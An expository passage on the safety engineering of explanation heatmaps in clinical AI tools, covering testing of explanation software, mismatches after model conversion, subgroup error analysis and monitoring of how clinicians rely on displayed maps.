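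The software that draws an explanation rarely has its own specification or tests. It may compute gradients, smooth them, group the highest scores and draw circles on a resized photograph. A mistake at any step can misplace a circle even if the prediction is correct. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer tool whose developers had to revise their hazard analysis after deployment. One new hazard was a correct positive result with a tissue map that marked too little.

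Before deployment, developers often convert a model to a smaller version with less precise weights. If that version cannot compute gradients, the heatmap may come from the original model while the prediction comes from the converted one. The explanation software needs its own requirements and version number. Engineers can test it on a linear model, whose correct scores they can calculate by hand, and on photographs in which they have moved a lesion by a known distance.

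A negative prediction may give the clinician nothing to review. The Navarre tool, for example, draws circles only when it proposes referral for retinopathy. Information other than a heatmap could help. An ECG system could print the QRS duration beside every negative result, since a value of 140 milliseconds should make a clinician doubt a report of normal conduction. A retinal system could outline areas too dark to analyse.

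Few studies test explanations on the model's errors or report results by patient group, although clinicians most need help when the model is wrong. A model with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors in 1,000 test cases. Hawkins and colleagues describe a kidney-failure model whose training data were 93.6% male. A 1,000-case test set with the same proportions would include 64 women and about three errors in their cases, too few to show whether explanations help clinicians notice mistakes in women. Developers can collect extra errors from each group. When they compare faithfulness between groups, they should match cases by predicted probability, because faithfulness scores tend to be higher for confident predictions.

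Once a system is in use, hospitals may monitor its accuracy without recording how its explanations affect clinicians. Clinicians might gradually stop checking a circle that is usually right, and the model's accuracy would not reveal this. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between continuous checks of the model against its requirements and periodic reviews of whether those requirements still fit the way people work. Explanations need both kinds of monitoring. The hospital could store each displayed map with the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis, then track how often clinicians accept wrong predictions with and without a map. The safety case should specify in advance what rate would lead the hospital to switch the maps off.
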